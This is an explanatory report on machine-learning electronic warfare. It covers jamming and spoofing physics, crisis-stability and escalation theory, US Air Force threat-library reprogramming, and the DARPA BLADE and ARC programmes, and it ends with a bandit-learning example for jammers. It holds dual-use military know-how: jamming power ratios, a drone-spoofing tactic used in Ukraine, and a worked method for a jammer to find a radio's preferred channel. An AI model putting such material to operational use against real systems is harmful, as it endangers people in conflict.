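# AI-Enabled Electronic Warfare: Rapid Adaptation, Escalation and Crisis Stability

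## Electronic warfare and crisis stability explained

Electronic warfare is the military use of radio and other electromagnetic energy to attack, protect or exploit signals. Official American and NATO texts now often call it "electromagnetic warfare". Armed forces use radio to talk, steer drones, detect aircraft by radar and find their own position by satellite, and an opponent can try to disrupt each of these uses. For decades, engineers spent weeks or months in laboratories developing new ways to disrupt signals and to counter disruption. They loaded the results into aircraft and ships as threat libraries, which are files of known signals with prepared responses. Machine learning, in which software learns from data or trial and error instead of only following rules written by people, could cut that time to seconds. Some strategists fear that a contest at that speed would make a crisis between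 states more likely to end in war.

### Radio links, radar and satellite navigation

A radio link needs a transmitter and a receiver tuned to the same frequency. The transmitter varies a radio wave's strength, frequency or phase to encode a message, and the receiver recovers the message from those variations. A remotely piloted drone usually depends on one link that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and another that sends video back. Jamming disrupts a link at its receiver, so a jammer close to the drone can block the commands while the pilot still sees clear video. To disrupt the video, a jamming signal must reach the pilot's antenna.

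Radar combines a transmitter and a receiver. It sends out a pulse, picks up the echo and times the gap between them. Radio waves cover 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the echo returns after 100 microseconds, the signal has travelled 30 kilometres out and back, and the aircraft that reflected it is 15 kilometres away.

Satellite navigation also depends on timing, but the user's receiver transmits nothing. Each American GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns, which are its three position coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock. A signal that arrives one microsecond late adds 300 metres to the measured distance, so a false signal with slightly wrong timing can shift a drone's apparent position without any visible fault.

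*The Invisible Battlefield*, a study by Clark and Walton for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, divides electronic warfare into attack, support and protection. Attack covers jamming and deception. Support means monitoring who is transmitting, where and how. Protection keeps one's own signals usable, for example by changing frequency or transmitting too faintly for the enemy to notice. In practice, these activities are hard to separate from each other or from civilian life, because radio energy travels at the speed of light and no boundary contains it. Transmitting also reveals the transmitter's location. Clark and Walton argue that a powerful search radar, even if AI control makes it highly adaptable, can be a poor choice against China, whose forces can place many passive receivers around the likely battlefield to locate it.

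### Why distance and power decide a jamming contest

Radio energy spreads out as it travels, so the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. Double the distance and a quarter of the power arrives. For a jammer and an operator competing for the same drone, the textbook comparison is:

jammer's strength ÷ operator's strength = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

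If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from a jammer, and both transmit at 1 watt, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 100 times stronger, because received power falls with the square of distance. The operator would need 100 watts to match it from the same spot. The balance also shifts as the drone flies. If the operator and jammer are 11 kilometres apart, their signals are equally strong when the drone is halfway between them, but the jammer's is 441 times stronger when the drone is half a kilometre from the jammer. This is the reasoning behind Clark and Walton's proposal for small, cheap, uncrewed jammers that make up for low power by getting close.

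The calculation assumes open air, identical antennas and a jammer on the right frequency, and the last assumption matters most here. If the operator's radio hops unpredictably among 100 channels, a jamming crew that cannot tell which channel comes next has to spread its single watt over all of them. Only a hundredth of a watt falls on the channel in use, which cancels the jammer's hundredfold advantage. Knowing the opponent's signal can help a jammer as much as a far more powerful transmitter would, which is why there is interest in jammers that learn.

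A radar signal weakens on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of range. When an aircraft doubles its distance from a radar, the echo drops to a sixteenth, but noise from a jammer aboard the aircraft drops only to a quarter because it travels only one way. This kind of jamming therefore works best at long range and fails as the aircraft gets close.

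Navigation satellites are at the greatest disadvantage against jammers. They orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and each transmits the equivalent of roughly 500 watts towards the Earth. A 1-watt jammer 10 kilometres from a receiver is 2,000 times closer, which makes its signal four million times stronger for the same transmitted power. The satellite transmits 500 times more power, so the jammer's signal arrives about 8,000 times stronger. The satellite signal is also fainter than the receiver's own background noise. The receiver recovers it by matching the incoming signal against a stored copy of the satellite's code, which offsets part of the jammer's advantage, but often not enough to protect an ordinary civilian receiver.

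### Jamming and spoofing in practice

In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), an account in the *Kyiv Independent*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" compares the signal between a Russian drone and its operator to a song playing from a speaker. The basic jamming method is to drown out the song with a much larger speaker. If the listener can still pick out the words, it works better to play another rapper with a similar voice at the same speed, which makes the original hard to follow. The first method takes only power, but the second also requires the crew to know the characteristics of the signal they are imitating.

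Jammed drones behave differently depending on their programming. Some fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's crews exploit this by switching the interference off when a drone retreats and on again when it advances, until it runs out of fuel. Spoofing goes further and makes the receiver accept a false signal as real. For a time, the unit could pose as the Russian operator and send a drone a command to reconnect. The drone then dropped its real controller, failed to find it again and fell to the ground. The analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that any advantage is temporary because someone always develops a countermeasure.

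False positions also work against missiles. *Cum au ajuns rachetele rusești să confunde Kievul cu Lima* (Ilie, 2026) reports that Russian missiles registered Kyiv as Lima, and attributes Ukraine's reliance on electronic defences to its severe shortage of conventional ones. An electronic warfare system that guards Kyiv is also called Lima. *How the Lima EW system helps protect Kyiv from Russian missiles* (Shulman, 2026) reports that the electronic defences come on five seconds after the air-raid alert.

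Jamming and spoofing don't work on a weapon that needs no outside signal. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that Kyiv has two electronic "domes", one against satellite navigation and one against radio control, but that autonomous Shahed attack drones still strike the city.

### Crisis stability

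A crisis, the stage between peace and war, is stable when neither side sees a gain in striking first. The American economist Thomas Schelling set out the classic version of this idea in a RAND Corporation paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and then in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to shoot out of fear.

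Schelling tested whether such fear really reinforces itself by assigning values to the outcomes. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war that both start at once is worth 0. A successful surprise attack gains *h*, and suffering one loses *h*. Each side also faces some chance *p* that the other will attack regardless, through irrationality, error or a hidden preference for war. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*) − *ph* and attacking is worth (1 − *p*)*h*, so waiting is better as long as *p* is below 1 − *h*. If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, the limit is 50 per cent. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough to make one side attack, and the other side, foreseeing this, attacks too. Below the limit, two calculating players who both know the odds stay at peace, and worrying about each other's worries does not add to the danger.

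This is more reassuring than the burglar story, but it depends on calm players and good information. When Schelling gave each side a warning system that makes mistakes, the spiral returned. The system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it "retaliates". That raises the odds of a false alarm, which gives the opponent reason to become more afraid too. Electronic warfare bears most directly on this version of the argument, because jamming and spoofing corrupt the evidence a government uses to decide. Schelling noted that both sides would be safer with less sensitive settings, but an agreement would be hard to enforce because neither can observe what rule the other will follow in an emergency.

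Writers differ on how broadly to define crisis stability. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, limits it to situations in which nobody has, or perceives, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other side is about to. He adds that conventional weapons are now relevant if they could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or its ability to operate them. A University of Maryland paper, *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, uses a broader definition that covers any incentive to pre-empt or escalate. This definition suits electronic warfare better because a side may be tempted to start by blinding a radar. "Strategic stability", a term often used alongside crisis stability, adds a second condition, which Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, describes as the absence of any incentive to expand nuclear arms.

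Critics of crisis stability theory have long objected that states fight over politics, not because of the properties of their weapons. Acton agrees but replies that Schelling never said otherwise, and that instability matters once relations are already close to breaking. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, goes further. He finds that Schelling and his contemporaries often oversimplified the history of surprise attack, and he doubts that stability is always desirable. Schelling himself advised President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961 to plan any nuclear use as a "war of nerve", meant to raise the shared risk until Moscow gave way. A government that expects its opponent to back down first may want a crisis to feel dangerous, so technology that makes it more dangerous will not necessarily deter that government.

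### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. By this definition, escalation is partly a matter of opinion, so an act that one side considers routine can outrage the side it affects.

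Deliberate escalation is a step that a government chooses to take, as Germany did in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of crippling the British economy. In electronic warfare, a government escalates deliberately if it jams a rival's military satellites after the rival has declared them off limits. The remedy is deterrence, which means persuading the other side that it would lose more than it gained by escalating.

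Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act escalates a conflict in a way the actor did not intend. *Inadvertent Nuclear War* (1982), by the political scientist Barry Posen, warned that the pressures of a conventional war could drive leaders to decisions they did not intend or want to make. His later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), treats nuclear escalation as something that naturally accompanies ordinary fighting on land, at sea and in the air. In one of his cases, a European war, NATO would have suppressed Soviet air-defence radars for sound tactical reasons. Moscow, with its early warning crippled, might have feared a nuclear first strike and used its own weapons while it still could. A modern example would be a fleet that jams a coastal radar to hide its ships, unaware that the defender also relies on that radar for warning of nuclear attack. Strategists call this sharing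 of systems between conventional and nuclear forces entanglement. Threats do not prevent inadvertent escalation, because nobody has decided to escalate. Each side needs to learn where the other's thresholds lie, which is difficult when revealing a threshold also means revealing a weakness.

Accidental escalation begins with an event that nobody ordered. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The British raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities systematically. In electronic warfare, a spoofing transmitter could similarly send an attack drone off course and into a town in a neutral country. Training, reliable equipment and clear rules of engagement reduce the risk but don't remove it.

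Real events mix the three kinds of escalation. A government that retaliates because of a false report escalates both deliberately and by accident. Morgan and colleagues also point out that measures to deter an enemy's deliberate escalation may make accidents more likely.

### From faster jamming to war: the chain of claims

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, applies Posen's framework to artificial intelligence in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that AI speeds up spirals of action and reaction and leaves leaders less time and fewer options to de-escalate. His examples concern disinformation and cyberattack, so they support the same argument about jamming only indirectly. Morgan and colleagues make a more modest point about technology in general. They hold that people, rather than weapons, cause escalation, but that a force that can fight faster can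 also cross thresholds faster.

For electronic warfare, the argument needs four claims to hold:

1. **Learning makes adaptation fast.** Jammers, radios and radars that learn during a mission find working answers to unfamiliar signals in seconds or minutes, outside the laboratory and against an enemy who is trying to fool them.
2. **Fast systems interact unpredictably.** When two such systems meet, each changes in response to the other, and together they produce behaviour that neither side's engineers tested or foresaw.
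3. **The results are misread or trigger force.** A commander takes the interference for the opening of an attack, or answers it with missiles instead of more jamming. Commanders could make that mistake long before any jammer learned anything, so cases of misreading do not by themselves show that AI adds to the danger.
4. **Leaders lose the time to correct the error.** Events outrun the telephone calls, second looks and deliberate pauses with which governments have kept earlier incidents small. A jammer that adapts in a second does not have this effect if the decision to fire still takes a day.

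## From stored threat files to learning in flight

The first claim in the escalation argument is that learning makes adaptation fast. This is hard to test because officials, companies and researchers use "adaptation" for at least four things: looking up a stored response, adjusting automatically by fixed rules, reprogramming by people, and learning during a mission. Only the last is cognitive electronic warfare. American forces already do the other three to varying degrees, but as far as public sources show, learning during a mission was still being tested at the end of 2025.

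### Four kinds of adaptation

When a fighter's warning receiver picks up a radar, it measures the pulses, including their frequency, length and repetition rate, and compares them with its threat library. If it finds a match, it shows the pilot what kind of radar is nearby, and the jammer can start the technique stored with that entry. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) call this a memory game in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force. This approach worked well while each radar's circuitry fixed the signal it could send. In 1938, for example, Britain's Chain Home, the first operational military radar, was wired to send 25 pulses a second, each lasting 20 microseconds.

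If damage to the antenna or changes made by the radar's crew push the signal slightly outside the recorded range, a strict comparison fails. Engineers can anticipate such variations and write rules that accept a partial match and revise the expected values. The aircraft then adjusts without help, but only within the limits the engineers foresaw. Vedula and colleagues use the word "adaptive" only for systems of this kind.

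If the radar's crew switches to a pulse pattern that no rule covers, the aircraft cannot adapt by itself, so the air force has to update its library. After the aircraft lands, analysts work out what it recorded, programmers write a new library entry, and maintainers load the entry before a later flight.

A system that learns during a mission would deal with the new pattern immediately. In C4ISRNET's *What is the difference between adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare* (2016), Werner Dahm, then chair of the Air Force's scientific advisory board, described a system that provokes enemy equipment, examines the response, tries a few waveforms (signal patterns) and quickly finds one that works. Karen Haigh, who co-wrote a textbook on cognitive electronic warfare, gives a fuller definition in JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview. She says the system must predict what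 will happen in the spectrum, choose actions that serve a goal and learn from the results, all within the time the mission allows and with little human supervision. She contrasts this with the fixed model in an airport luggage scanner.

By Haigh's definition, a product can use machine learning without learning in flight. Engineers may train a neural network on thousands of recorded signals and freeze it before take-off. The network might recognise signals that a lookup table could not, but its settings will not change during the flight.

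Visible change is a poor guide to whether a system is learning, as a frequency-hopping radio shows. Two such radios use a shared secret key and clock to compute the same sequence of channels, and they may switch many times a second. They are following a stored plan, because nothing they receive affects the sequence, and they would hop in the same way whether or not they were under attack. If the designers add a rule to skip any channel with too many errors, the radio adjusts by fixed rules. If a technician loads a new key every morning, people have reprogrammed it. The radio would learn only if its encounters with a particular jammer changed how it chose channels afterwards.

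The jammer may be the side that learns. A simple example of a cognitive process, according to Vedula and colleagues, is predicting an opponent's frequency hops. A jammer that could predict them would not need to spread its power over a hundred channels. But a hopping sequence computed from a good secret key has no usable pattern, so prediction should work only against schemes that are weak or badly used.

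Modern radars raise the same difficulty. In a software-defined radar, a program sets signal features that used to be fixed in the circuitry, so the radar can change waveform from one pulse to the next and produce patterns that no analyst has recorded. Vedula and colleagues compare it to a synthesiser that can imitate any instrument in an orchestra. Specialised receivers can sometimes still identify the hardware from small flaws in the signal. These radars can defeat a threat library without learning anything, and they are the main reason the Air Force wants its own equipment to adapt faster.

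### How the US Air Force reprograms its aircraft

The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), a manual with a supplement for the fighter wing at Osan in South Korea, divides the work into four processes: detecting a change in signals, determining its impact, reprogramming and delivering the result. At Osan, the work covers equipment such as radar warning receivers, jamming pods and decoys. Most of the urgent changes affect only the threat library, which the Air Force calls a mission data file. Others alter the operational flight program, the code that runs on the aircraft's computers, and take much longer.

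Vedula and colleagues asked the people who do the work to estimate how long each step takes, so the figures below are not measurements. The best case is an emergency, when staff put other work aside.

| Step | Best case | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse the signal | Up to 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Share and archive the data | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
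| Characterise the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write a threat-library update | Within 1 week | 6 months | Never, if the intelligence is missing |
| Or rewrite the flight program | 6 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) | 3 years (F-16) |
| Test the update | 9 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) | 12 months (F-35), 24 months (F-16) |
| Load it on the aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

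Collection can be slow because the enemy has to switch the radar on while a suitable sensor is in range. Computers process a recorded signal in seconds, but if it doesn't match anything on file, people have to study it and may have to ask for more recordings. They then build a model of the emitter. Warning receivers differ in how they measure signals, so programmers cannot write one threat file and copy it to every aircraft.

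The long testing times in the table seem to describe changes to the flight program, because Vedula and colleagues say elsewhere that a threat-library update needs only hours of testing. Flight programs take longer because engineers must recheck the whole aircraft for safety and security after changing one function. Programmers sometimes avoid the wait by putting a workaround in the threat library to make the system behave as they want, but these workarounds can clash with later updates. Loading also has a minimum time, since maintainers have to remove equipment that could start a fire and refit it afterwards.

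Official targets are much shorter than these estimates. The manual requires urgent changes to reach the field within 72 hours, and in an emergency the reprogramming centre must work on nothing else, around the clock. Colonel Josh Koslov, a former commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which does much of this work, told C4ISRNET that within three hours his unit could update more than half of the 70 systems it handled. His successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, wanted to go faster still. In DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming* (2024), Fenner said that the wing was used to sending out new files once a year but was "pretty fast" when an exercise put it in crisis mode.

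Vedula and colleagues, by contrast, found that even a priority update for a single known threat could take weeks or months. Their interviews date from 2020 and 2021, when the wing was new or did not yet exist, so some of the difference may be real progress. The figures also have different starting points. The manual's target for releasing an urgent change runs from when someone confirms that the change is necessary, and the three-hour goal applied to priority threats. Neither figure includes the months that analysts may need to find and understand a signal they have never seen.

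The Air Force has also shown that it can deliver a new file to an aircraft in flight. In 2021 an F-16 over Nevada became the first of its type to receive one, according to Air Force Reserve Command's *F-16 receives in-flight software update during recent flight test*. Henley's *Eglin unit helps AWACS with first-time, in-air update* describes a later test in which an AWACS radar aircraft recorded signals over Texas and sent them by satellite to a squadron in Florida, which sent back an updated file. An officer involved in the test said that the old process took days or months, according to Tinker Air Force Base's *AWACS demonstrates historic firsts, receives and processes in-air EW updates in minutes*. People still did the reprogramming, but they did it within a single flight. The process also depended on a satellite link, which a capable enemy would try to jam.

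### RAND's case for seconds to minutes

Some threats allow slower updates. Vedula and colleagues accept updates that take a year or more for old radars that seldom change, and weeks to months for more capable ones observed in peacetime. In a conflict with a weaker enemy, they accept hours or days. They conclude that the whole cycle of sensing, recognising and responding must take seconds to minutes only when facing the most advanced radars and jammers during a conflict.

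That requirement comes from interviews, military doctrine and two invented scenarios, one set around the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad and the other in the Arctic. It reflects the speed at which enemy systems "can or soon could adapt", so it is partly a forecast. If those systems adapt more slowly than expected, an air force could manage with faster reprogramming by people.

If the forecast is right, automating the present process will not be enough. The experts whom Vedula and colleagues consulted thought that basic automation might make it ten times faster, which would turn months into days. The rest of the gain would have to come from moving the work onto the aircraft. The study examines four technologies that this would require:

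- learning software that can deal with unfamiliar signals;
- data systems that carry recordings from aircraft to the people and computers that need them;
- flight software in separately packaged parts, so that engineers can change the jammer without retesting the flight controls;
- onboard computers powerful enough for the learning software but small enough for a fighter.

These case studies describe what the Air Force would need to build, and none is a trial of a working system. Vedula and colleagues rated learning software as only moderately mature because nobody had fielded it or trained it on enough real signals. They recommended that the Air Force start with fixed-rule systems. It could use learning systems in intelligence aircraft and on stored recordings, where mistakes would matter less, before putting them in fighter cockpits.

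The obstacles they list are mostly mundane. Too many steps need a person, safety certification takes months, and there are too few specialists and test computers. Requests for updates travel through personal contacts, so some may never arrive. Many aircraft that could record enemy signals lack the recorder or storage to do so, and where recordings exist, secrecy rules or a manufacturer's contract may keep them from the analysts.

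### BLADE, ARC and the forecasts of 2016

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began working on learning systems a decade before RAND's study. *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) dates the first project, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), to 2010. BLADE targeted radios that adjust themselves to interference and the mobile phones that insurgents used to set off roadside bombs. According to DARPA's *BLADE* page, the software was meant to characterise a new radio threat, devise a countermeasure and use changes in the enemy's transmissions to judge the damage.

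Judging whether jamming worked is hard because a jammer has no access to the receiver it is trying to disrupt. If an enemy radio goes quiet, the jamming may have worked, or the operator may have finished talking, and a system that guesses wrong will adapt based on a false result.

Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, or ARC, followed in 2012 and applied the same approach to radars. DARPA wanted software that could isolate an unknown radar among many friendly, hostile and neutral signals, work out what threat it posed, transmit a countermeasure and check the effect, all in real time. The agency planned to add the software to existing equipment without rebuilding the radio hardware.

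Lockheed Martin (2016), the main contractor for BLADE, reported that its engineers tested the system in flight in 2016. They spent several hours in a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, jamming test signals from military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links, while more than 25 people from government organisations watched. The company said that the system countered advanced threats "in minutes, not months", but its release included no success rate and no account of how far the test signals differed from those used in development. The flight was good evidence that the method could work outside a laboratory, but weaker evidence that it would work against an enemy trying to mislead the jammer.

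In December of that year, six months after the BLADE flight, Dahm presented the study of uncertain and adaptive threats by the advisory board he chaired. The board had surveyed the available learning algorithms and asked what performance was realistic in the near, middle and long term. Dahm called true cognitive electronic warfare the "Holy Grail" and the hardest level to reach. He was much more confident about simpler automatic adjustment, which he said offered surprising benefits and was achievable on the Air Force's own timescales.

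The developers were more hopeful and expected the technology to reach the battlefield within a decade, according to Defence Industries' *Pentagon Looks To Adaptive EW Systems To Thwart Future Adversaries* (2016). In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, the DARPA programme manager Paul Tilghman predicted five to ten years and thought the remaining hurdles were more cultural than technical. He also argued that electronic warfare was a good place to try autonomy, because the system controls no lethal weapon and can correct a bad decision almost at once. That is reasonable for the jammer, but a correction may come too late if the other side has already taken the jamming for the start of an attack.

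### What American forces had by 2026

The developers' decade ended in September 2026. In December 2025 Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that some cognitive tools were in testing and evaluation but that "full integration and operational use has not happened yet". Official statements over the following year are consistent with that. *'Integration is harder than invention'* (Harper, 2026) reports a speech that William Bailey, then the Air Force's acting acquisition chief, gave on 8 December 2026. Bailey said the service was working on machine learning that can quickly characterise new and ambiguous emitters, and he asked companies for cognitive algorithms that the Air Force could test and explain. He would have had less reason to ask if the Air Force already had such algorithms in service.

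The Air Force has meanwhile kept investing in people. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the service had activated another squadron to reprogram threat files, this time for command, surveillance and rescue aircraft and for a missile that homes in on radars. Fenner toured an industry show looking for tools to automate parts of the job but was "not sold yet" (*Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

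Officials do describe using AI in combat, but for getting intelligence to crews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told the Senate in May 2026 that his staff had used AI since the first day of Epic Fury, the American operation against Iran. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that the tool turns top-secret intelligence about threats into a form that crews are allowed to see and delivers it to cockpits in two to three seconds, where people had needed 20 to 30 minutes. This may well have saved aircraft, as Conley said, but nothing in the testimony suggests that the tool reprogrammed a jammer.

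The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026) reports a test in Nevada in which an AI model gave the pilot its own identification of emitters in flight, a first for the aircraft. According to Lockheed Martin, which built both the aircraft and the model, engineers then labelled the new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight. This would be much faster than the times in RAND's table. But people retrained the model on the ground, so by Haigh's definition the aircraft did not learn in flight. Lockheed Martin has an interest in the result, and a demonstration can skip the certification required for an operational fleet.

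Other work is at an earlier stage. In 2024 the Air Force gave the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Texas, a $6.4 million contract for algorithms that sort millions of radar pulses and pick out signals missing from threat libraries. The Army's planned jammer for vehicles, VMEWS, is meant to use AI for rapid reprogramming, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics.

Secrecy limits what we can conclude from this. Tilghman would not discuss schedules or test methods for BLADE and ARC because of the subject's sensitivity, and neither DARPA's programme pages nor Lockheed Martin's release gives the systems' success rates. A classified jammer that learns in flight could exist, but the official statements cited here do not name one, and they show the Air Force still trying to obtain software it can trust.

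### China, Russia and Europe

Almost all of this evidence is American and reveals little about other countries. Vedula and colleagues describe advanced adversaries whose radars change waveform under software control, but they treat an enemy with cognitive electronic warfare as a future possibility. American officials warned, according to Tilghman's interview, that the United States had fallen behind Russia and China in electronic warfare. Those warnings concern electronic warfare as a whole, where a country can lead through powerful jammers and well-trained crews, without cognitive systems.

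The war in Ukraine offers better evidence of how quickly Russia adapts, but a fast response alone doesn't show whether engineers or an algorithm produced it. In Europe, Haigh points to CESMO, a NATO standard that lets allied forces share what they detect in the spectrum in real time. She says the United States has largely failed to adopt it and many American specialists have never heard of it. CESMO could supply data to learning systems, but its existence does not show that any European force has such systems. The evidence here therefore leaves open whether China, Russia or a European state has fielded a jammer that learns during a mission, and American progress is a poor basis for guessing.

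### Institutions or technology?

Haigh thinks the hardest problems are institutional. In the JED interview, she blames slow procurement and contracting and the separation between military services, and says permission to share data is harder to get than the technology for sharing it. She also says that, contrary to common belief, AI doesn't need large, power-hungry processors, because engineers can shrink a model to fit the device. At an industry event covered in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, she criticised people who say they will never let AI make decisions in the field, even though unfamiliar emitters can be lethal in less than a minute.

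Much of the American evidence supports her. RAND's list of obstacles includes secrecy rules, manufacturers' contracts and missing recorders, none of which better algorithms would remove. Bailey told the December 2026 audience that integration had proved harder than invention, because the Air Force has to connect hardware and software of very different ages. Air Combat Command describes an exercise in which the wing tested a system for analysing flight data from several kinds of aircraft in one place, which mainly requires access to the data and common formats.

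These systems are still hard to build and test. Vedula and colleagues quote Haigh's own textbook on the difficulty of collecting and managing data, which is described there as perhaps the hardest part of building such a system and, as a rule of thumb, 80 per cent of the work. Recordings of enemy signals are often poor, late and unlabelled, so methods that succeed with millions of labelled photographs do not transfer easily to them. Testing is difficult because two aircraft with the same software could learn from different surroundings and then classify the same emitter differently, one as a threat and the other as harmless. A system trained on a test range might also learn to recognise the range's own transmitters.

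Reform could release recordings that the armed forces already hold, but it could not supply the signals that an enemy uses only in war, when intelligence aircraft cannot safely fly close enough to record them. A jammer that learns in flight is most useful against those signals, but they are also the ones engineers have the least data to prepare it for.

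## How a jammer, a radio or a radar learns from its opponent

A jammer that encounters a signal nobody has recorded has to learn by trying responses and observing what changes. A radio or radar under attack can learn about a jammer in the same way. Most of the published research described here uses simulations in which both sides follow simple mathematical rules. These simulations are much simpler than real combat, but they show how many attempts a system needs to find a response that works, and how quickly that number rises when the system cannot clearly measure the effects of its responses.

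### The learning loop

A learning system repeats five steps: it senses the signals around it, classifies them, acts, assesses the effect and updates its estimate of what works. For example, when a radio's messages begin to fail, it measures the energy on each of its channels, classifies the cause as a jammer rather than a hill blocking the signal, and moves to another channel. The receiver at the other end reports whether the next message arrived. The radio then raises or lowers its score for that channel and starts the next cycle with the updated scores.

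Recognising signals and choosing responses require different kinds of learning. For recognition, engineers usually train a neural network beforehand on labelled examples, which then labels each new signal as, for example, "noise" or "false echo". The system must still choose a response. Engineers seldom have a list of correct responses to train it on, because the best response depends on the opponent, so the system uses reinforcement learning. It tries a response, receives a reward such as the amount of data delivered, and comes to favour the responses that have brought higher rewards.

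Researchers often study how to recognise jamming separately from how to respond to it. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the two tasks for a radar. One network sorts jamming into three types: noise aimed at the radar's frequency, false targets at the wrong distance, and dense clusters of false targets. A second network, which learns by trial and reward, uses that label to choose the radar's next signal. The first network's overall accuracy was 14.51 per cent better than that of a standard image-recognition network, but only 1.41 per cent better than that of a support vector machine, a much older statistical method. Telling three known types apart may therefore not be the hard part. The network can also assign only these three labels, so it would mislabel a fourth type.

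### Bandits and regret

The simplest version of the choice problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and learns only about the machine he plays with each coin. A gambler who settles on a favourite too early may miss a better machine, while one who keeps testing them all wastes coins on machines that have already proved poor.

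Regret measures the reward lost while learning. It is what a player who knew the best machine from the start would expect to win, minus what the learner won. If the best machine pays 40 coins per 100 plays on average and the learner collects 30 in 100 plays, the regret is 10. Under a good method, regret keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of plays. If it grows with the square root of that number, a regret of 10 after 100 plays becomes 100 after 10,000, so the average loss falls from a tenth of a coin per play to a hundredth.

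*Jamming Bandits* (2014) applied this framework to a jammer that starts with no knowledge of its target's strategy or of the radio conditions. The "machines" are the jammer's possible settings, and the best one might be the setting that blocks the most data for the least energy. Thornton and Buehrer noted in *Linear Jamming Bandits* (2022) that learning can be slow when there are very many settings. Their method assumes that similar settings have similar effects, so trying one also gives evidence about others like it. The method can also start from prior knowledge of the target's transmissions, so intelligence files would still shorten a learning jammer's search.

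### A worked example with four channels

Suppose a radio uses four channels. It transmits on one of them 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because that channel is the clearest, and on each of the others 20 per cent of the time. In every time slot, a jammer picks one channel and finds out whether it hit the radio. If it spreads its attempts evenly, it hits the radio in 25 per cent of slots. Once it has identified the channel the radio uses most, it can stay there and hit the radio in 40 per cent of slots.

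The jammer needs enough observations to distinguish a real preference from a run of luck. A standard formula for comparing two channels gives the number:

observations per channel = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of time that the radio spends on the two channels. The factor 7.84 depends on the error rates the jammer's designers accept, in this case a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference that does not exist and a 20 per cent chance of missing one that does. For shares of 40 and 20 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04 = 78.4, or 79 observations per channel after rounding up. Four channels require 316 slots, or about 3 seconds at 100 slots a second.

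During those 316 slots, a jammer that divides its attempts evenly can expect 79 hits. One that knew the favourite from the start could expect 126, so the regret is 47 hits. Bandit methods reduce this loss by moving towards a promising channel before the evidence is conclusive. A receiver that covers all four channels would also help, because every slot would give evidence about all of them. The jammer could then find the favourite in about 110 slots just by listening, but it would not learn whether jamming would stop the message.

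The radio can make the search much harder by weakening its preference. If it uses the favourite channel 30 per cent of the time and divides the rest equally, the jammer needs about 686 observations per channel to find the favourite. That takes 27 seconds and raises its hit rate only five percentage points above guessing. If the radio chooses all four channels with equal probability, and each choice is independent of the others, the jammer hits 25 per cent of the time whatever it does, because there is no pattern to learn. A radio that cycles through channels one, two, three and four also uses them equally, but a jammer that spots the cycle can hit it every time.

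### The cost of hopping evenly

A simulated drone radio arrived at nearly the same policy by trial and error. Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, gave it 16 channels and a jammer that records which channel tends to follow which. The radio learned to hop almost uniformly at random, so the jammer's records no longer helped predict the next channel. This agrees with the four-channel reasoning, but the researchers had also included a small bonus for variety in the reward, which pushed the radio toward random hopping.

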